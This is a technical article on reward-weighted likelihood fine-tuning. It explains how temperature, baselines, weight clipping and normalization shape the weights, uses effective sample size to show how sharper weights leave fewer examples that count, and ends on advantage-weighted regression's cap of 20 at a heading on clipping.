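# Temperature, Clipping and Normalization of Reward Weights in Weighted Likelihood Training

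## What reward weights do in likelihood training

Reward-weighted likelihood training fine-tunes a model on existing examples, such as logged robot movements, recorded game play or answers written by a language model. Each example comes with a reward, a number that scores how good it was. Training works as in ordinary imitation, except that examples with higher rewards influence the model more. The approach goes back to reward-weighted regression, a robot learning method that Peters and Schaal published in 2007. Researchers have since applied it to offline reinforcement learning (learning to act from a fixed log of past behavior), recommendation and language models.

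Weighted likelihood training is attractive largely because the model does not have to produce new samples during training, and nobody has to estimate how good an untried answer would have been. The code also stays close to ordinary fine-tuning. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) taught question-answering models to ask clarifying questions by modifying the standard fine-tuning routine in an open-source library. The difficulty is that the weights become uneven. If a few examples carry nearly all the weight, the model in effect trains only on those examples, however large the dataset is.

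### The weighted loss

Write x for a prompt, y for an answer and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on N examples minimizes

L = −(1/N) Σ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

which is the same as maximizing the average log-likelihood of the examples. Every example counts equally; *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the gradient with a weight of 1 on each one. A poor answer therefore teaches the model as strongly as a good one. Reward weighting replaces the 1 with a weight w:

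L = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), where wᵢ = exp((rᵢ − b)/τ).

Here r is the reward, b is a baseline and τ is the temperature. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training with these weights fits the model to the original data distribution multiplied by exp(r/τ) and rescaled to sum to one. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives this result for simulated robots and game tasks. Two answers that were equally common in the data end up with probabilities in the ratio exp((r₁ − r₂)/τ).

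### Temperature, baseline, clipping and normalization

The temperature τ sets how large a reward difference must be to change the weights substantially. An answer whose reward is τ higher than another's gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight, so the weights become more uniform as τ increases. Some papers instead use the inverse temperature η = 1/τ, which gives w = exp(ηr), so a higher η makes the weights less uniform.

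The literature uses β for both the temperature and its inverse. Peng and colleagues divide the exponent by β, as does *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025), a method for language models, so β is a temperature in both papers. *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, multiplies by β, as does *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, who call β an inverse temperature. Setting β = 10 therefore gives gentle weights (τ = 10) in Peng and colleagues' formula and sharp ones (τ = 0.1) in Kostrikov and colleagues' formula.

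The baseline b is a reference reward for a prompt or, in robotics and games, for a state (the situation in which the agent acts). Reward minus baseline is the advantage. Subtracting b multiplies all the weights on one prompt by the same factor, exp(−b/τ), so it preserves the ratios between answers to that prompt but changes how much the prompt counts relative to others. Suppose every answer to a hard prompt scores 0.7 below the matching answer to an easy prompt, and τ = 0.3. Without a baseline, the hard prompt gets about a tenth of the easy prompt's weight (exp(−0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.097), even though its answers differ in quality by just as much. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward removes this difference in weight.

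Weight clipping lowers every weight above a chosen cap to the cap. Exponential weights grow quickly with reward, and Peng and colleagues introduced a cap because occasional huge weights could make the gradients explode. The drawback is that all answers with weights above the cap then count equally in training, even if their rewards differ.

Weight normalization divides the weights by their sum or mean over a group of examples, and the choice of group affects how much each prompt counts. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025), which trains a small language model on scored answers, normalizes over the answers to each prompt, so every prompt receives a total weight of one and the baseline drops out of the formula. Other methods normalize over the whole batch, the small set of examples used for one parameter update, and so preserve the differences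 in weight between prompts. Without normalization, each prompt counts in proportion to the average weight of its answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their own method, where the loss omits the per-state normalizer and therefore matches the reward-tilted target under a somewhat different mix of states from the one in the data.

### Effective sample size

The usual summary of how uneven a set of weights is, the effective sample size (ESS), is

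ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits Kish's 1965 work for the effective sample size (ESS) formula for weights that sum to one, 1/Σ wᵢ². If the examples' gradients are independent and have the same variance v, their weighted average has variance v/ESS, the same as a plain average of ESS examples. A weighted batch of 256 with an ESS of 30 is then about as noisy as an unweighted batch of 30.

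ESS runs from 1, when a single example holds all the weight, to N, when all weights are equal. If k examples share the weight evenly and the rest have none, it equals k. Examples with weights near zero stay in the dataset, but *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) describes such units as nearly discarded. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) gives an exact formula relating ESS to the spread of the weights: ESS = 1/(1/N + Ns²), where s² is the variance of the weights after they are scaled to sum to one. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change ESS, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes. Dividing a batch's weights by their mean therefore leaves its ESS unchanged, as does subtracting one baseline from every reward. Temperature, clipping, and baselines or normalizers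 that differ from prompt to prompt do change it.

Effective sample size (ESS) is a rule of thumb. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) examines its use in importance sampling, which uses weights to correct for drawing samples from the wrong distribution. The paper concludes that the formula relies on so many approximations that it is hard to call it even a reasonable estimate of the intended quantity. Two of its objections also apply to training. The formula uses only the weights, so if the heavily weighted examples also have unusually large gradients, the real noise is worse than ESS suggests. It also ignores duplicates, so four copies of one answer with equal weights have an ESS of 4, though the model sees only one distinct answer.

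### Four answers to one prompt

In this example, one prompt has four answers with rewards 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. At τ = 0.3 with no baseline, the raw weights are exp(reward/0.3), or 28.0, 14.4, 5.3 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum, 48.7, gives normalized weights of 0.575, 0.295, 0.109 and 0.021. The squares of the normalized weights add up to 0.431, so the ESS is 1/0.431 = 2.32. The same steps at a higher and a lower temperature give the other rows.

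| Temperature | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0 | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.358 | 0.293 | 0.217 | 0.132 | 3.59 |
| τ = 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.295 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 2.32 |
| τ = 0.05 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.00004 | 0.000000002 | 1.04 |

If the four answers were equally common in the data, each row also gives the probabilities a perfectly fitted model would assign to them. At τ = 1, training is still close to plain imitation, and the worst answer keeps 13% of the weight. At τ = 0.05, the answer with reward 0.8 gets almost no weight, although it is nearly as good as the best one.

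As τ grows, the weights approach equality (at τ = 10 they lie between 0.236 and 0.261) and the method approaches ordinary fine-tuning, which is the uniform limit. As τ approaches zero, the method approaches the greedy limit, where only the best-rewarded answer keeps any weight, or the best few share it if they tie. Kostrikov and colleagues describe the same pattern in their own setting, where training behaves like copying the data when the inverse temperature is small and aims to recover the action with the highest estimated value when it is large. Filtered imitation, which is ordinary training on only the answers that pass a threshold, also discards weak answers but weights the remaining ones equally.

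Wang and colleagues ran a small sweep of inverse temperatures, training a driving policy for TORCS, a car-racing simulator, on ten matches by a good rule-based driver and ten matches of random actions. An inverse temperature of 0 weights all examples equally, which is plain imitation, and it scored 2,710 points per episode. Values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 scored 5,583, 6,832, 7,670 and 9,492. The score was still rising at the highest setting, so the sweep doesn't show whether sharper weights eventually hurt. The setup also favored weighting, because half of the data was noise that the rewards could identify.

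The effect of clipping depends on the baseline. For the four answers at τ = 0.3, subtracting their mean reward of 0.575 gives raw weights of 4.12, 2.12, 0.78 and 0.15. A cap of 2 then lowers the top two weights to the same value and raises the ESS from 2.32 to 2.81. Without the baseline, the same cap gives weights of 2, 2, 2 and 1, with an ESS of 3.77, and nearly all the information in the rewards is lost. A cap copied from another method is therefore hard to interpret without that method's temperature and baseline.

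### Reward standardization is a different operation

Reward standardization subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation σ before the exponential, whereas weight normalization divides the weights by their sum after it. Only standardization makes the result independent of the units in which the answers were scored. If a grader had marked the four answers out of ten, giving 10, 8, 5 and 0, the ESS at τ = 1 would fall from 3.59 to 1.28, and weight normalization would not prevent this. The standardized rewards are 1.13, 0.60, −0.20 and −1.53 on either scale, so their ESS at τ = 1 is 2.60 in both cases.

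A temperature is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The unit-free measure is the sharpness ησ, the reward spread divided by the temperature. The four rewards have σ = 0.377, so the rows of the table have sharpness values of 0.38, 1.26 and 7.5. Wang and colleagues handled the units similarly, dividing the advantage by a running estimate of its typical size, which kept the meaning of their β stable across environments.

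Mukherjee and colleagues use the reward itself as the weight, with no exponential, so a constant offset matters. In their example, rewards between 9 and 10 produce gradients about ten times larger than the same rewards shifted to between 0 and 1, and the estimate is noisier. They therefore standardized the rewards over several sampled conversations for the same question. This makes some weights negative, so training pushes the model away from the content of below-average conversations. Their training objective is a lower bound on the expected reward when rewards are non-negative, but standardizing the rewards removes this guarantee.

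Standardizing rewards within each prompt can amplify noise. Two answers with rewards 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and +1, exactly as two answers with rewards 0 and 1 do. If the 0.01 difference is only scoring noise, the model trains on it as strongly as it would on a real difference of 1.

### Overall scale and the optimizer

Multiplying every weight by a constant c multiplies the loss and its gradient by c. Under plain gradient descent, which changes the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by c. In the example with four answers, at τ = 0.05 with no baseline, the best answer has a raw weight of exp(20), about 485 million. With a baseline of 1.0, its weight is 1. The baseline leaves the normalized weights and the ESS unchanged, but without it the updates are about 485 million times larger.

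Most large models are trained with Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which keeps running averages of the gradient and its square. Each update divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. Scaling every gradient by a positive constant c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c, so c cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. According to *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), the size of an update scales with the learning rate times the gradient under plain gradient descent, but with the learning rate alone under Adam.

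The cancellation holds only if c stays the same from step to step. Suppose the gradients are otherwise steady and one batch has weights 100 times larger than usual. With Adam's default settings, that batch causes an update about 3.3 times the normal size. The spike fades from Adam's average of gradients sooner than from its average of squared gradients, so later updates shrink to about a third of their normal size for hundreds of steps. Dividing each batch's weights by their mean prevents this.

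The scale of the reward weights also matters when something else in the training has a fixed size. Wang and colleagues train their policy together with a network that predicts rewards, and they add the two losses with a fixed coefficient, so larger reward weights shift the sum toward the policy loss, whichever optimizer they use. Scale also matters under gradient clipping, which is separate from weight clipping and shrinks a batch's whole gradient when its length passes a limit. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* sets that limit at 1.0. Larger weights push more batches past the limit, and clipping then shrinks all of their gradients to the same length.

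## How sharper weights reduce the number of examples that count

Sharper reward weights move the model further toward high rewards but leave it fewer examples to learn from. When the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, both effects have exact formulas that depend only on the sharpness ησ.

### Gaussian rewards

Suppose the rewards in the data have mean m and standard deviation σ. The density of a reward r is then proportional to exp(−(r − m)²/2σ²). Training with weights exp(ηr) fits the model to this density multiplied by exp(ηr). Completing the square in the exponent gives

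exp(−(r − m)²/2σ² + ηr) ∝ exp(−(r − m − ησ²)²/2σ²).

The weighted reward distribution is a Gaussian with the same spread and a mean higher by ησ², or ησ standard deviations.

Weighting examples by exp(ηr) moves the reward distribution away from that of the original data. If the original rewards are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the log of the ratio between the new and old densities at reward r is η(r − m) − (ησ)²/2. Under the new distribution r − m averages ησ², so the KL divergence from the original distribution is (ησ)² − (ησ)²/2 = (ησ)²/2 nats. The weights depend only on an answer's reward, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole answers is the same.

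For a large dataset, the effective sample size (ESS), as a fraction of the number of examples N, approaches the squared mean of the weights divided by the mean of their squares. If the weights are exp(ηr) and the rewards r are Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, the mean weight is exp(ηm + (ησ)²/2) and the mean squared weight is exp(2ηm + 2(ησ)²). The fraction therefore approaches exp(−(ησ)²).

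| Sharpness ησ | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5σ | 0.125 | 78% |
| 1 | 1σ | 0.5 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 1.5σ | 1.125 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 2σ | 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3σ | 4.5 | 0.012% |

If a grader's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the rows correspond to gains of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 points. The gain grows in proportion to ησ, while the KL divergence grows with the square of ησ. Going from ησ = 1 to ησ = 2 raises the gain by one standard deviation and divides the ESS by 20. At an ESS fraction f, the gain is σ√ln(1/f), so an ESS of 10% of the examples allows a gain of 1.5σ, and an ESS of 1% allows only 2.1σ. Several rounds with a smaller η, each on fresh samples, could reach a high reward without such a low ESS in any one round.

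The formulas are approximately right for other reward distributions when the weights are gentle. *BRAT* (2026) derives two identities that show why. Let V(t) be the variance of the rewards after weighting them at inverse temperature t. The gain in mean reward is the integral of V(t) from 0 to η, and the KL divergence is the integral of t·V(t) over the same range. If the variance stays at σ², these integrals are ησ² and (ησ)²/2. If the rewards have a maximum, the variance shrinks as the weights concentrate near it, and further sharpening raises the mean reward less.

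### What happens in a batch of 256

For a batch of 256 examples at ησ = 3, the formula gives an ESS of 0.03, but ESS is never below 1. The formula uses the average of the squared weights over the whole distribution, and most of that average comes from rewards about 2ησ standard deviations above the mean. At ησ = 3 that is 6 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one example in a billion scores higher. A batch of 256 almost never contains one, so the weight concentrates on the highest-reward examples in the batch.

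The next table shows the size of the error for 256 rewards placed at evenly spaced quantiles of a Gaussian, roughly like a typical batch.

| Sharpness ησ | ESS from the formula | ESS in the batch | Gain in the batch | Largest single weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 199 | 201 | 0.49σ | 1.4% |
| 1 | 94 | 104 | 0.96σ | 4% |
| 1.5 | 27 | 45 | 1.39σ | 9% |
| 2 | 4.7 | 20 | 1.76σ | 17% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 6 | 2.26σ | 37% |

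Raising ησ from 2 to 3 increases the weighted mean reward by half a standard deviation and cuts the ESS from 20 to 6. These values vary between random batches, mostly because the best reward varies. The best reward here is 2.8σ above the mean. If it were 3.3σ above, the ESS at ησ = 2 would be about 7 instead of 20.

The highest of n Gaussian rewards lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, which is 3.3σ for n = 256 and 4.8σ for n = 100,000. This estimate is somewhat high for small n. With the correction from *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (Levien and GrandPre, 2026), the most likely maximum of 256 rewards is about 2.7σ above the mean.

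This maximum limits how sharp the weights can usefully be. With rewards measured from their mean, the n weights should add up to about n·exp((ησ)²/2), while the largest one is about exp(ησ√(2 ln n)). The two are equal at ησ = √(2 ln n), and near that point a handful of examples hold most of the weight. The same transition occurs in the random energy model, a simple physics model of disordered materials in which a system that is cold enough gets stuck in its few lowest-energy states. Levien and GrandPre use this model to study a learning problem in which a softmax, which uses the same kind of normalized exponential weights, picks out the highest-scoring item in a set.

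Three of their results carry over directly to reward weights:

- Up to ησ = √(2 ln n), the weighted mean reward follows the Gaussian formula. Beyond it, the mean stays near σ√(2 ln n), because sharper weights cannot find a better example than the best one in the set.
- The formula for the squared weights fails at half that sharpness, about 1.7 for n = 256. In the table, the two ESS columns accordingly separate well before the gain departs far from ησ.
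- Past the threshold, the expected sum of squared normalized weights (1/ESS) approaches 1 − √(2 ln n)/(ησ). At twice the threshold it is one half, which corresponds to about two examples however large n is.

These limits hold for very large n, and convergence to them is slow, which is why the ESS in the table is still 6 near the threshold. *Universality Classes for Extreme Value Statistics* extends the random energy model beyond the Gaussian case and finds the same concentration. Below a critical temperature, a finite number of terms hold nearly all of the total weight, even as the number of terms grows without bound.

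### How many examples a target needs

Weighted likelihood training works much like importance sampling, because it draws examples from the data distribution and weights them to represent the reward-tilted one. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that if the log-weights cluster around their average under the target distribution, the number of samples needed is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. The estimate is accurate with many more samples than this and unreliable with many fewer.

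For Gaussian rewards, exp(KL) is exp((ησ)²/2), which is 1.6 examples at ησ = 1, 7.4 at ησ = 2 and 90 at ησ = 3. It equals n at a sharpness of ησ = √(2 ln n), the same threshold as before. A batch therefore runs out of suitable examples at about the sharpness where its weights collapse onto the best few.

The rule gives only a rough estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis allow a margin in the exponent proportional to the standard deviation of the log-weights, which is ησ in the Gaussian case. At ησ = 3, the rule gives about 90 examples, but a margin of one standard deviation either way gives a range from about 4.5 to about 1,800. Reliable training may need far more than 90.

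They also describe what goes wrong when the sample is too small and the weights are normalized to sum to one. Nearly every sampled example then has some property that few examples in the target have. With reward weights, for example, the batch might contain only mediocre answers. Normalization still gives those answers a total weight of one, so the model trains on them as if they were good.

An estimate based on the variance of the weights gives a much larger requirement. Keeping an ESS of at least 1 requires about exp((ησ)²) examples, the square of exp(KL), or about 8,100 at ησ = 3. This quantity equals one plus the χ²-divergence, a measure of distance between distributions based on squared weights. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses it to state necessary and sufficient sample sizes. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) never exceeds this quantity and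 that the gap between them has no upper limit. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same inequality as an upper bound, ESS ≤ n/exp(KL), for language models that train on stored samples.

Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that sample sizes based on the variance are often far larger than good performance requires. Rare, enormous weights inflate the variance, but they are absent from most samples. They have less effect on the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the weights. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) therefore proposes a second effective sample size, N divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalized weights and equal weights. For the four answers in the previous section at τ = 0.3, this second measure is 2.7, compared with 2.3 for the usual ESS.

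The relevant n is the batch size for the noise in one update, and the dataset size for the range of good answers the model can learn from. If training normalizes weights over the answers to one prompt, n is the number of those answers, which is often small. With eight answers, the threshold √(2 ln n) is about 2. The weights on n examples can diverge from equal weights by at most ln n nats, which is 2.1 nats for eight answers and 5.5 for 256. *ExpBoN* (2026) proves the same bound for the output distribution of its method, which selects one of n sampled answers at inference time.

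### Gradient noise and the origin of the ESS formula

Gradient noise scales as 1/ESS because the batch gradient is a weighted sum, Σ w̃ᵢgᵢ, where w̃ᵢ are the normalized weights and gᵢ the examples' gradients. If the gradients are independent with variance v and the weights are fixed, the variance of this sum is v·Σ w̃ᵢ², or v/ESS. In the batch of 256 at ησ = 2, ESS is 20, so the variance is about 13 times larger than with equal weights and the typical error about 3.6 times larger. *FOSSIL* (2025), which weights examples in small and unbalanced datasets, uses the same expression for its weighted loss and notes that its generalization bounds depend on ESS instead of n.

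The estimate v/ESS holds only if the weights are nearly unrelated to the gradients, a condition that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Stable Asynchrony*. Reward weights may not meet it, because the highest-rewarded answers can be unlike what the model usually writes. If the gradients of those answers have twice the usual standard deviation, the noise variance is about four times v/ESS.

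ESS comes from both Kish's work on surveys and importance sampling, where Kong introduced it in a 1992 University of Chicago technical report. Kong asked how many samples drawn directly from the target would give the same variance as N weighted samples. His approximate answer was N/(1 + Var(W)), where W is the weight scaled to have mean one. With Gaussian rewards, Var(W) is exp((ησ)²) − 1, so the ESS is the same fraction of N, exp(−(ησ)²), as in the calculation above.

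Elvira and colleagues traced the derivation and found that Kong stopped at this expression. They found no published article containing the final step to 1/Σ w̃ᵢ², the version that practitioners compute, only a 2010 blog post by Robert, one of Elvira's co-authors. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that nothing guarantees the terms they dropped are small.

### When ESS misleads

ESS can be high because a batch has missed the examples that matter most. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an extreme case that is easy to adapt to rewards. Suppose a million answers are equally common, and all have weight 1 except for one excellent answer with a weight of about a million. The target distribution puts half of its probability on that answer, but a batch of 256 has only about a 0.026% chance of containing it. Almost every batch therefore has equal weights and an ESS of 256, even though it is missing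 half of the target probability. At τ = 0.1, a reward difference of about 1.4 produces such a weight.

The problem is milder when rewards are Gaussian. Elvira and colleagues compared the formula with the true effective sample size for two Gaussians of equal spread whose means differ by 0 to 3 standard deviations. Weighting Gaussian rewards produces this mismatch, with the means ησ standard deviations apart. With 4, 16 and 256 samples, the formula always overestimated the true value, and the gap widened as the distance between the means grew. They point out that the true value can approach zero when the variance is infinite, while the formula never gives less than 1.

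The formula can also understate the true ESS. This happened for some settings in a second experiment, where the two Gaussians had the same mean and the sampling distribution was wider than the target. A low ESS from the formula therefore does not prove that an estimate is poor.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a different diagnostic, the expected share of the total weight held by the largest example. A possible rule, they suggest, is to accept a sample if this share is below 1%. In a test with binomial distributions, the share showed that small samples had not converged, while the estimated variance was misleadingly low. The rule is strict for training batches, since the largest of 256 Gaussian rewards holds 1.4% of the weight at ησ = 0.5. The rule also fails in the million-answer example, as Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* lists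 a related formula, one divided by the largest normalized weight, which gives 2.7 for the table's batch at ησ = 3.

Computing the effective sample size (ESS) at several batch sizes helps check whether the smaller batches are missing important examples. When Gaussian rewards are well covered, the ESS fraction stays about the same as the batch grows, and a falling fraction indicates that the smaller batches were missing important examples. At ησ = 3, the fraction is 2.3% for 256 examples and falls toward 0.012% as larger samples include more extreme rewards. The check cannot detect an example that is absent from the whole dataset.

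### Binary and heavy-tailed rewards

Many language model tasks have binary rewards, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of the answers is correct, the weights take two values, 1 and R = exp(η), and the ESS fraction is

(1 − p + pR)² / (1 − p + pR²).

As η grows, the ESS fraction falls toward p, the share of correct answers, but never below it. The greedy limit is the same as filtered imitation on the correct answers. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, so σ = 0.3. At ησ = 3, weighting raises the share of correct answers from 10% to almost 100%, a gain of 3σ, and the ESS fraction is 10%. Gaussian rewards give the same gain at an ESS fraction of 0.012%. The KL divergence is at most ln(1/p), or 2.3 nats here, compared with 4.5 in the Gaussian case. Sharp weights still leave too few examples when p is low. If only one answer in 256 is correct, they leave about one.

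The ESS also has a minimum when rewards are confined to a fixed range. *AWLS* (2026), a method for training robot manipulation policies, rescales the advantages in each batch to lie between 0 and 1 and uses an inverse temperature of 3. The largest weight is then at most R = e³ ≈ 20 times the smallest, and the ESS of a batch of n is at least 4nR/(1 + R)², or about 46 for a batch of 256. The ESS reaches this minimum when about 12 of the 256 advantages are 1 and the rest are 0. Real batches have advantages spread between 0 and 1, so their ESS is well above the minimum.

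The ESS fraction falls faster when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are more common than under a Gaussian. For example, if rewards follow an exponential distribution, with density proportional to exp(−r/σ), the ESS fraction is (1 − 2ησ)/(1 − ησ)² when ησ is below 0.5. At ησ = 0.4 it is 56%, compared with 85% for Gaussian rewards. At ησ = 0.5 the average squared weight becomes infinite and the ESS fraction falls toward zero as the dataset grows, whereas for Gaussian rewards it would be 78%. At ησ = 1 the average weight is also infinite, so the weighted distribution that training is supposed to approach does not exist.

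When ησ is between 0.5 and 1, the KL divergence is finite but the variance of the weights is infinite. At ησ = 0.8 the divergence is 2.4 nats, so exp(KL) is only about 11. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* concludes that roughly exp(KL) samples are needed, but *Beyond exponential tilting* notes that the mean squared error can still be infinite. A moderate sample may therefore work most of the time but occasionally be dominated by one example. Standardizing the rewards does not help, because it changes their scale but not the shape of the tail. Clipping the weights does limit the influence of extreme examples.

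### Measurements from language model training

Most available ESS measurements for language models are for weights other than exp(ηr). They show how quickly ESS can fall in practice, but not how a particular reward temperature would affect it.

The measurements closest to reward weights come from *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), which uses stored answers to estimate how well a model would do if it generated N answers and kept the highest-scoring one. It weights the answers by the rank of their scores. On 3,973 prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the effective sample size (ESS) fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to roughly 25 at N = 256 and roughly 10 at N = 512, where only one prompt in 200 had any weight. These figures are close to the theoretical values of about 31 and 16, because the ideal weights for best-of-N selection have an ESS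 of about 2/N of the sample.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies exponential reward weights to fixed pools of language model answers and computes the weighted reward and KL divergence for each pool. The KL divergence also limits the ESS. A divergence of 2 nats would mean that the ESS is at most 13.5% of the pool.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a case in which the effective sample size (ESS) collapsed completely. The paper's method trains a model to imitate a sharpened version of another model's output distribution, and it reweights 16 candidate texts as it generates them in blocks of 64 tokens. In one configuration, the log-weights had a spread of about 37 nats per block, far above ln 16 ≈ 2.8. The ESS stayed at 1 out of 16 from the first block onward, so the method was in effect choosing one candidate at random. The code raised no error, and the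 training log looked normal. Generating the candidates from a better-matched distribution removed the largest source of spread, and the ESS fraction during training was then between 0.39 and 0.64.

Importance weights that correct for outdated samples also degrade quickly, because each weight is a product of many probability ratios. *TeamTR* (2026), which trains teams of language model agents, measured this on competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B. For a team of three reusing old samples, the effective sample size (ESS) fraction fell from 0.42 after one agent's update to 0.18 after two agents' updates, and the largest weight grew from 87 to 312.

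Huang and colleagues connect low ESS with failed training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using samples from a version of the model up to 10 updates old. Although they capped the weights at 8, the ESS fraction declined and then collapsed, after which the model diverged sharply from the one that had produced the samples and its accuracy dropped. Their remedy multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ESS fraction, relative to its value with fresh samples, and adds a baseline chosen to minimize gradient variance. It reached 71.6% on a held-out mathematics test in 93 GPU-hours, compared with 72.0% in 134 GPU-hours for training on fresh samples. They compute ESS from the weights before capping, so the cap cannot hide how uneven the weights are. For reward weights, ESS after clipping better indicates the noise in the update, while ESS before clipping shows how uneven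 the weights were.

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) raises each importance weight to a power α between 0 and 1, choosing for each prompt the largest α that keeps the ESS fraction above a target. The same step would work for reward weights, where raising exp(r/τ) to the power α is the same as using the temperature τ/α. With Gaussian rewards and enough examples, a target ESS fraction of 50% corresponds to ησ = 0.83, and a target of 10% to ησ = 1.5. Some robotics methods choose the temperature by limiting the KL divergence, which also limits ησ because the KL divergence is (ησ)²/2 for Gaussian rewards.

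## Advantage-weighted regression: a baseline, a fixed temperature and a cap of 20

Peng and colleagues published advantage-weighted regression (AWR) in 2019 for training simulated robots and game characters. AWR weights each recorded action by exp(advantage/τ), with the temperature τ set to 0.05, and caps the weights at 20. At such a low temperature, many actions reach the cap. AWR then trains almost equally on every action that did clearly better than average, much like filtered imitation.

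### The algorithm

AWR repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts for about 2,000 time steps. The algorithm stores the states, actions and rewards in a replay buffer that holds the most recent 50,000 steps.
2. A value network V(s) learns to predict the return from each state, which is the sum of later rewards with distant ones discounted. It takes 200 gradient steps on batches of 256.
3. The algorithm subtracts V(s) from the return that followed each action to get the advantage A.
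4. The policy takes 1,000 gradient steps, also on batches of 256, to minimize −(1/N) Σ min(exp(Aᵢ/τ), 20) log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

The value network learns from the whole buffer, which mixes the actions of many earlier policies. A positive advantage therefore means that an action did better than the average of those policies in that state. To reduce noise, Peng and colleagues use TD(λ), which replaces part of each observed return with the value network's predictions from the previous iteration.

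The exponential weights come from a constrained optimization problem. Peng and colleagues look for the policy with the highest expected advantage whose average KL divergence from the recorded behavior μ stays within a limit. The solution is

π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) exp(A/τ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state sum to one and τ is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit. A tighter limit gives a higher τ. Earlier methods recompute τ during training so that the limit holds, but Peng and colleagues found that a constant was also effective. The price is that the sharpness ησ changes whenever the spread of the advantages changes, for example as the policy improves. Like the loss of Wang and colleagues, theirs leaves out Z(s).

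### How the cap turns weighting into a filter

The weight reaches the cap of 20 when A = 0.05 × ln 20 ≈ 0.15, so actions with advantages of 0.15 and 15 get the same weight. An average action has a weight of 1, and an action with an advantage of −0.15 has a weight of 0.05. AWR therefore acts mostly as a filter that keeps actions with advantages above about 0.15 at full weight and nearly discards those below about −0.15, with a gradual transition in between.

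How narrow that edge is in practice depends on the scale of the advantages, and Peng and colleagues don't mention rescaling rewards or advantages before the exponential. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, their trained policy scores 9,136 points over a 1,000-step episode, or about 9 points a step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from a typical state is then about 900. An edge 0.3 wide is extremely narrow compared with returns of that size, and almost every action would get a weight of either 20 or practically zero.

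Some implementations standardize the advantages first. d3rlpy, an open-source library of offline reinforcement learning algorithms, does this over 2,048 steps at a time, then divides by the temperature, exponentiates and caps the result at 20. With τ = 0.05, the cap applies to actions whose advantages are more than 0.15 standard deviations above the mean. Anyone reusing that temperature has to know whether it was chosen for raw or standardized advantages.

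The next table shows the effect of a cap of 20 when the advantages are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, in a large dataset. The gain is how much the weights raise the mean advantage.

| Temperature | Actions at the cap | ESS fraction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = σ | 0.14% | 40% | 0.98σ |
| τ = 0.5σ | 6.7% | 29% | 1.26σ |
| τ = 0.2σ | 27% | 39% | 1.04σ |
| τ = 0.05σ | 44% | 47% | 0.86σ |
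| τ near 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.80σ |

Lowering the temperature τ first makes the weights less even, as it does without a cap. Below about 0.5σ, it makes them more even again because more actions reach the cap. As τ approaches zero, AWR gives equal weight to all actions with a positive advantage and no weight to the rest. Without the cap, only the single best action would keep any weight in this limit. At τ = 0.05σ, a batch of 256 has an ESS of about 120 with the cap, whereas without it one action would hold nearly all the weight.

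Sharp weights with a tight cap can therefore resemble gentle weights with no cap in ESS and gain. At τ = 0.05σ, the capped weights have an ESS of 47% and a gain of 0.86σ. Uncapped weights reach the same ESS at a temperature of about 1.15σ, with a gain of 0.87σ. However, the capped weights drop the poor actions and treat the rest alike, while the gentle weights favor the best actions and keep some of the poor ones.

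An early version of d3rlpy had a default temperature of 0.05, and a later version raised it to 1.0 with the same cap of 20. For standardized advantages, this change lowers the ESS only from 47% to 40%, but it reduces the share of actions whose weights are capped from almost half to about one in 700.

### Clipping trades bias for variance

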